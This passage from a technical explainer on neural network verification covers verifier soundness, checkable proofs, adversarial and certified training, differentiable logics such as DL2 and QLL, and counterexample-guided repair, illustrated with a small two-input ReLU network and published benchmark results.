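All the wrong answers were false proofs. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN had solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly, using attacks and a mixed-integer solver. These problems are unusually sensitive to rounding because a satisfying assignment meets the conditions for a violation with no margin, so a tiny rounding error can hide the violation. The false proofs are therefore a poor guide to how often α,β-CROWN is wrong on ordinary networks.

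The experiment is also weak evidence for JET. Both of its correct answers were counterexamples, so it didn't prove any properties. NeuralSAT solved four times as many problems and made no errors, although it doesn't guarantee its answers against rounding errors.

Tsao and Talbot also criticise Gurobi, which several verifiers use. On a test problem with sines and cosines, three of the six values Gurobi returned were outside the intervals that a sound solver had computed, but by less than 10⁻¹³. An error that small would matter only for a query with an extremely small margin.

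### Proofs that another program can check

Instead of making the whole verifier trustworthy, developers can have it write down a proof for a much simpler program to check. For the two-input network at ε = 0.7, the proof could be a list of cases, each with a reason why the margin is at least 0.4:

| Case | Margin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | 1.8 − ReLU(x1 − x2) | x1 − x2 is at most 1.4 |
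| First active, second inactive | 1.8 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 is at most 1.4 |
| Both active | 1.8 − 2·x1 | x1 is at most 0.7 |

The checker has to confirm that the three cases cover the whole box and that each reason is valid. Why the verifier chose these splits doesn't affect the check, and the checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. If a bug made the verifier skip a case, the checker would reject the proof. Anyone could then check the UNSAT answer, as they already can with a SAT answer.

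The main drawback of these proofs is their size. For the tenth ACAS Xu property, the splits that Reluplex made would give a proof with more than 88,000 final cases. In a deep network, each case also depends on bounds for units in earlier layers, and the proof must justify those bounds too. Simplifying the network can reduce the number of cases. At ε = 0.4, for example, the proof could show that merging the two units never raises the margin, and then that the merged network's margin is at least 0.2.

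Ladner and colleagues note growing research on such proofs, including work by Duong and colleagues and by Elboher and colleagues. They describe requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal, so a verifier can still win without supplying any. Even a checked proof covers only the network it describes, so a proof about the real-number network doesn't rule out the second computer's violation at (0.898, 0.351).

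## Using counterexamples to train networks

A training algorithm can also use a counterexample as a training example, adjusting the weights until the property holds for that input. Ordinary training data rarely contains such inputs, so a program has to keep searching for them during training as the weights change.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples as low as possible. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each example with the highest loss in the ball around it:

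min over θ of the average, over all examples (c, y), of [ max over x in B(c) of L(f_θ(x), y) ].

Here c is an input, y is its label, B(c) is the L-infinity ball around c, and f_θ is the network with weights θ. This method is called adversarial training, and each step has two parts:

1. The inner search looks for the input with the highest loss in each ball, usually with PGD.
2. The outer step treats the inputs it found as fixed training examples and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers their loss.

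We can follow both parts on the two-input network if we make its output weights trainable:

m(x) = 1.8 − v1·ReLU(x1 + x2) − v2·ReLU(x1 − x2).

With v = (1, 1) this is the original network, which violates the property at ε = 1. The loss is max(0, −m), where m is the margin, so it is 0 when the margin is at least 0 and otherwise equals the size of the violation. At a violating input, raising v1 or v2 raises the loss at a rate equal to the output of the first or second unit, respectively. With a step size of 0.15, the outer step therefore subtracts 0.15 times each unit's output from its weight.

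| Round | Input found | Unit outputs | Margin there | New weights | Lowest margin in the box afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | −0.2 | (0.7, 1) | −0.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0 and 2 | −0.2 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.4 |

The first round raises the margin at (1, 1) from −0.2 to 0.4. But the second unit is inactive there, so v2 doesn't change and the margin at (1, −1) is still −0.2. The second round corrects that corner, and the property then holds in the whole box.

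The result depends on which counterexample the search returns. With the original weights, every point on the right edge of the box has a margin of −0.2. If the search had returned (1, 0), where both units output 1, one update would have given v = (0.85, 0.85) and a lowest margin of 0.1.

### Why the training loss can be misleading

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the input that the search finds in a ball. This loss is a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, so if the search misses the worst input, the training loss can reach 0 while the network still violates the property.

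This can already happen after the first round of the example. The update reduced the violating share of the box from 5.25 percent to about 1.1 percent, but the worst violation is as bad as before. PGD now reaches a violation from only half of the starting points, down from three quarters with the original weights. From the top triangle it moves to (1, 1), the corner that training has just repaired, and stays there with a margin of 0.4. From the left triangle it doesn't move at all. A trainer who runs PGD once per round would therefore see a loss of 0 half the time, although the worst loss is 0.2.

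Training on counterexamples removes the violations that the search finds, so those that remain tend to be ones it misses. Testing the network again with the same search can therefore greatly underestimate how many violations the network still has.

### Turning a logical condition into a loss

So far the condition has been a single inequality. To train for a condition with several parts, a program needs a number that measures how badly the network violates the whole condition. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for computing such a number from a formula. An early one designed for neural networks came from Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*. Its main rules are:

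| Condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| t is at most t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

In the example, the first rule turns "0 is at most m" into the loss max(0, −m). DL2 has no separate rule for "not" because it first rewrites the formula until only comparisons remain. A strict inequality adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are equal.

Suppose two scores should each be at most 1,500, and a network gives 1,520 and 1,505. The losses for the two conditions are 20 and 5. If both conditions have to hold, the total loss is their sum, 25, and if one is enough, it is their product, 100. Once the second score falls to 1,500, the sum is 20 and the product is 0. Fischer and colleagues prove that the total loss is 0 exactly when the formula combining the conditions is true.

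Whether a DL2 loss is 0 is more meaningful than its size, which depends on the units of the scores. Expressing the same two scores in thousands divides the "and" loss by a thousand but the "or" loss by a million. The choice of units therefore affects how much the condition influences training, where the program adds the condition's loss to the ordinary prediction loss.

### Training a condition over a whole ball

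DL2 trains a network to satisfy a condition throughout a ball. An inner search looks for a violation in the ball by minimising the loss of the negated condition. An outer step then trains the network to minimise the loss of the original condition at the input the search found.

The search uses the negated condition because the loss of the original condition is flat wherever that condition holds. In the two-input network at ε = 1 with the original weights, max(0, −m) has a slope only in the 5.25 percent of the box where the margin is negative. A search that tried to raise this loss would get stuck if it started anywhere else, so it would find violations no more often than random sampling. The negated condition, "m is below 0", has the loss max(m, 0) plus the penalty at equality. This loss falls as the margin falls, so the search can follow it down to a violation from most starting points in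 the box.

Fischer and colleagues also found that the loss shouldn't include the constraint that x stays in the ball of radius ε around c. If the formula combines that constraint with "the score is too low", the search has to reduce two losses that may have very different sizes, and it tends to reduce only one of them. DL2 therefore removes the constraint from the formula, and PGD keeps x inside the ball by clipping.

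They trained networks with and without various conditions. Four of the results were:

| Condition, for inputs near the data | Data | Accuracy without and with DL2 | Condition satisfied without and with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right label's log-probability is above a threshold | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.18%, 92.18% | 0%, 99.95% |
| The output changes at most L times as much as the input | Clothing pictures | 92.79%, 81.10% | 0%, 98.64% |
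| A car scores higher as a truck than as a dog | CIFAR-10 photographs | 91.89%, 88.99% | 50.47%, 99.42% |
| Between two inputs, the output stays near the line between their outputs | Handwritten digits | 98.27%, 97.60% | 17.58%, 42.19% |

The first result seems to have almost no downside, but the condition is strong classification robustness, which doesn't guarantee the right label if the threshold is low. The percentages also come from tests, not proofs. Conditions over a ball made training roughly ten times slower because every update needs a separate search.

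Logical conditions can also partly replace labels. In another experiment, Fischer and colleagues trained a network to compute the shortest distance from one node of a graph to each of the others. They supplied rules that true distances satisfy instead of the right answers. One rule was that a node must have a neighbour whose distance differs from its own by exactly 1. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.0895 of a network trained on the right answers. Always predicting a distance of 1 gave an error of 0.668.

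### Property-driven training

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) extends this approach from balls to arbitrary boxes. Flinkow and colleagues split a property into a condition on the input, which becomes one or more boxes, and a condition on the output, which becomes a loss. The same program can then train for robustness around a picture or for a property like those of ACAS Xu. The training data for ACAS Xu isn't public, so they used a controller for a small gliding drone instead.

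The controller receives six numbers about the drone's motion and chooses a position for its centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. Flinkow and colleagues trained it for four properties separately:

| Property | No violation found after ordinary training | After training with DL2 | After training with fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at least 0.187 when far above the desired path | 34% | 98% | 98% |
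| Output between 0.184 and 0.19 when near the path at a suitable angle | 0% | 95% | 83–86% |
| Output at most 0.187 when just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly | 0% | 95% | 92% |
| Output changes at most 0.3 times as much as the input when near the path | 0% | 72% | 94% |

Fuzzy logics, the alternative in the last column, give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Each percentage is the share of test points where PGD found no violation.

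Along with this improvement, the controller's typical error rose from 0.00036 to between 0.00066 and 0.0022, or from 3 percent of the output range to between 6 and 18 percent. A controller that always outputs 0.187 would satisfy all four properties perfectly but couldn't steer the drone. So a high share of satisfied properties is meaningful only if the error also stays low.

A box also can't express every useful region. Each side of a box has to be a fixed number, but the path is a diagonal line, so being above it depends on two coordinates together. Flinkow and colleagues therefore had to approximate some regions. They also acknowledge that training on a loss gives almost no formal guarantee.

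### A loss with a slope everywhere

In DL2, the loss of a condition is 0 whenever the condition holds, no matter by how much. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logic, QLL, whose values can also be negative. A value of 0 or less means that a condition holds, and lower values mean that it holds by more. The condition that the margin m is at least 0 becomes −m, which has a slope wherever m does.

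For two conditions with values a and b, the rules are:

- "A and B" becomes (1/p)·log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ).
- "A or B" becomes −(1/p)·log(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ).

As the positive number p grows, the first formula approaches the larger of a and b, and the second approaches the smaller. The smooth maximum divides the training signal between both conditions, whereas an exact maximum would send all of it to the worse one. For example, when a is 2 and both b and p are 1, the first condition gets 73 percent of the signal and the second gets 27 percent.

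Smoothing introduces a small error around 0. The proof that a value of 0 or less means "true" applies only in the limit of infinite p. With p = 5, two conditions that both fail by 0.1 give an "or" value of about −0.04, which wrongly indicates that at least one of them holds.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues compared several logics on small image classifiers and then ran the verifier Marabou on a sample of test images. This is the most useful part of their study, because it shows how far a search and a proof can disagree. For handwritten digits, with ε = 0.2 and the condition that the right label has the highest score, the averages over five training runs were:

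| Training | Accuracy | No violation found by its own search | No violation found by the QLL search | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Gödel logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% |

Gödel logic is a fuzzy logic that uses the exact minimum for "and", and STL is a loss developed for properties of signals over time. After training with Gödel logic, a search with a better loss found violations for almost all of the images, although a search using Gödel logic had found none for 94.7 percent of them. This is probably because the loss for a comparison in Gödel logic is flat once the comparison holds, so the search during training rarely found violations to train on.

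For QLL, the QLL search and the network's own search use the same loss, so they gave nearly the same result. The proofs are therefore the fairer test. QLL had the highest proof rate, although it varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 23 points), and Marabou reached its 30-second limit on another 30 percent of the images.

QLL's advantage was smaller for some conditions. When the right label's score only had to exceed a threshold, QLL and STL both reached 93.4 percent on the digits. For a dice classifier that must not predict two opposite faces at once, QLL's best result was 82.9 percent and STL's was 82.4 percent, on a test set of only 68 pictures.

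DL2 may also do better than this comparison suggests. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues search for counterexamples by raising the loss of the condition itself, but in DL2 that loss is flat wherever the condition holds, so the search has no gradient to follow there. The original DL2 method instead lowers the loss of the condition's negation. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues also used very small networks and call their experiments purely demonstrative.

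### Certified training

Certified training replaces the inner search with a bound. For any set of weights,

loss at the input found ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ loss computed from the bound.

Adversarial training searches for inputs with high loss and trains the network to lower the loss on them. The search can miss the worst input, so the highest loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst loss. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst loss, usually computed with interval arithmetic. If this upper bound is small, the loss is small on every input it covers, including those the search never tried.

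In the two-input network at ε = 1, each unit outputs between 0 and 2. The interval bound on the margin is therefore 1.8 − 2·v1 − 2·v2. Training on this bound with the same step size gives:

| Weights | Interval bound | Actual lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The property already holds at (0.7, 0.7), but the interval bound is still negative, so training continues and makes both weights smaller than necessary.

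For weights of 0 or more, the actual lowest margin is 1.8 minus twice the larger weight, because no input makes both units output 2. The property therefore holds when both weights are below 0.9. The interval bound is positive only when v1 + v2 is below 0.9, which excludes half of the weight pairs for which the property holds.

This can reduce accuracy. Suppose the sign of the margin decides between two labels, and the training data also contains two points outside the box, (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), where the margin should be negative. At the first point only the first unit is active and outputs 3, so v1 has to be above 0.6. Likewise, the second point requires v2 to be above 0.6. The weights (0.7, 0.7) classify both points correctly and keep the whole box safe. But the interval bound is positive only if the weights sum to less than 0.9, so a network with a positive interval bound must get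 at least one of the two points wrong.

Training with tighter linear bounds has consistently given worse results than training with plain intervals, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). One explanation cited in the paper is that tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. Another is that training on intervals changes the network so that its interval bounds become tighter. In the example, the interval bound is exact if one of the two weights is 0, and its error grows with the smaller weight, which gives some idea of how training can tighten the bound.

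### Combining the two objectives

The best current methods for ReLU networks train on a weighted sum of the loss from an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst loss, and the loss from the interval bound, which is an upper bound. The sum isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound, so a low value doesn't prove that the worst loss is low. After training, a separate verifier has to check the network on each test image.

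AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, uses an ordinary adversarially trained network as a teacher to train a second network of the same design. One part of the loss compares the second network's probabilities on an attacked image with the teacher's on the original image, and the other is the interval loss.

The teacher's probabilities give the attack part a finite target. With a plain label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps raising the margin. But if the teacher gives one label a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the objective smoother.

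Their results allow a direct comparison of adversarial and certified training. The networks had seven layers, and certified accuracy is the share of test images for which α,β-CROWN proved that the network gives the right label throughout the ball:

| Data and ε | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
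| | Intervals only | 67.49% | – | 55.99% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | Intervals only | 48.51% | – | 35.28% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | Intervals only | 26.77% | – | 19.82% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The figures for intervals alone come from an earlier benchmark. "About 0%" means the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The sample is small, so if it is typical, we can be 95 percent confident only that the verifier would succeed on less than about 26 percent of the images.

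Despite these zeros, the adversarially trained networks may still be robust on many images. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the share of images that such a network classifies both correctly and robustly could be anywhere from almost 0 to 72.41 percent. For AD-CERT, it must be between 65.08 and 68.39 percent. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can currently prove it.

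Training for certification lowers ordinary accuracy more as the radius grows. AD-CERT lost about 9 points of ordinary accuracy compared with its teacher at 2/255, and 20 points at 8/255. On handwritten digits the loss was under 1 point, and the verifier proved robustness for 93.98 percent of the images at ε = 0.3.

AD-CERT leads earlier methods for ReLU networks by only 0.37 points on average across the three settings in the table. Melis and colleagues also report a second set of AD-CERT results for the same CIFAR-10 settings, with certified accuracies that differ from the first set by 0.12 and 0.24 points. A lead of a few tenths of a point could therefore be partly due to chance.

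At ε = 8/255, better results come from SortNet, a different type of network whose design limits how fast its output can change. It reached a certified accuracy of 40.39 percent and an ordinary accuracy of 54.84 percent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the unquestioned leaders for this setting. On Tiny ImageNet, however, SortNet's certified accuracy was 18.18 percent, about 10 points below AD-CERT's.

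### Repair with a verifier in the loop

Adversarial training discards its counterexamples after each step and never checks whether any are left. Counterexample-guided repair keeps them all and uses a verifier as the inner search. Boetius and colleagues analyse the following version:

1. Find the best weights for which the condition holds at every counterexample on the list. "Best" can mean the lowest training loss or the smallest change from the original weights.
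2. Run a verifier to find the input with the lowest margin.
3. If that input violates the condition, add it to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

If the loop stops, the property holds for the whole region, and the weights are at least as good as any similar weights that satisfy the property. This is because the list contains only some of the property's requirements, and adding the rest can't improve the best achievable result.

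For the earlier two-input network at ε = 1, the goal is now to find the smallest change to v = (1, 1) that makes the condition m ≥ 0 hold. The counterexample (1, 1) requires v1 to be at most 0.9, and (1, −1) then requires v2 to be at most 0.9. The third run of the verifier finds no violation, so the loop stops at (0.9, 0.9). Adversarial training changed v more, to (0.7, 0.7), because its step size was fixed.

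### When repair is known to finish

The loop could also go on forever, with each repair creating a new violation. Boetius and colleagues established the following:

| Model | Input region | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, with a linear condition | Box | The worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit, with a linear condition | Box | The worst, at a corner if possible | Yes |
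| Neural network | Bounded | The worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst | Not always |
| Any of these | Any | An arbitrary one | Not always |

The first result holds because a linear function on a box is always lowest at a corner. A box has finitely many corners, and once a corner is on the list, the repaired model can't violate the condition there again, so the loop eventually runs out of new counterexamples. For a neural network, the worst input can be anywhere in the box and can move whenever the weights change, so this argument doesn't apply.

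A simple model shows why an arbitrary counterexample may not be enough. It has one weight θ and outputs θ − x, which must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The loop starts at θ = 0 and searches for the smallest suitable θ, which is 1. If the verifier returns the worst input, x = 1, the first repair sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. But if the verifier returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, with values that approach 1/2, the loop never ends. Each input is a counterexample, and each repair raises θ just enough to remove it, but θ never exceeds 1/2.

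Real verifiers don't seem to behave so badly. Boetius and colleagues compared a verifier that stops at the first counterexample with one that always finds the worst. On ACAS Xu networks and a digit classifier, finding the worst counterexample usually meant fewer rounds, but each round took so much longer that stopping at the first was faster in most cases. They found no practical disadvantage to using arbitrary counterexamples.

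For linear models, the theory also led to a better method. Only the corners of the input box matter, so a program can list the requirements for every corner at the start and solve them together once. On linear models that predict where a database stores its entries, this method succeeded in 72 percent of cases under the stricter of two error limits, compared with 58 and 30 percent for two repair loops. It works well there because each model has a single input, so its box has only two corners. A box with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, which is too many to list.

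### Repair with an incomplete search

If the inner search is incomplete, the loop can stop while the network still violates the property. After the first repair of the two-input network, v is (0.9, 1) and the margin at (1, −1) is −0.2. A single run of PGD from a random point misses that violation half the time, and the loop would then stop. With ten restarts, the chance of missing it falls to about 1 in 1,000.

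Incomplete searches are still useful in the early rounds. Boetius and colleagues first ran PGD on the digit classifier and switched to a verifier only when PGD found nothing more. PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier, and it sometimes found worse violations. Ideally the verifier would run only once, to prove the property, but it often found violations that PGD had missed, so several more repairs were necessary.

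A repair that changes the weights as little as possible tends to leave the lowest margin at the limit. At v = (0.9, 0.9) the lowest margin is exactly 0, so rounding errors can make the running program violate the property. Requiring a margin of at least 0.1 during repair would give v = (0.85, 0.85) and leave some room for these errors.
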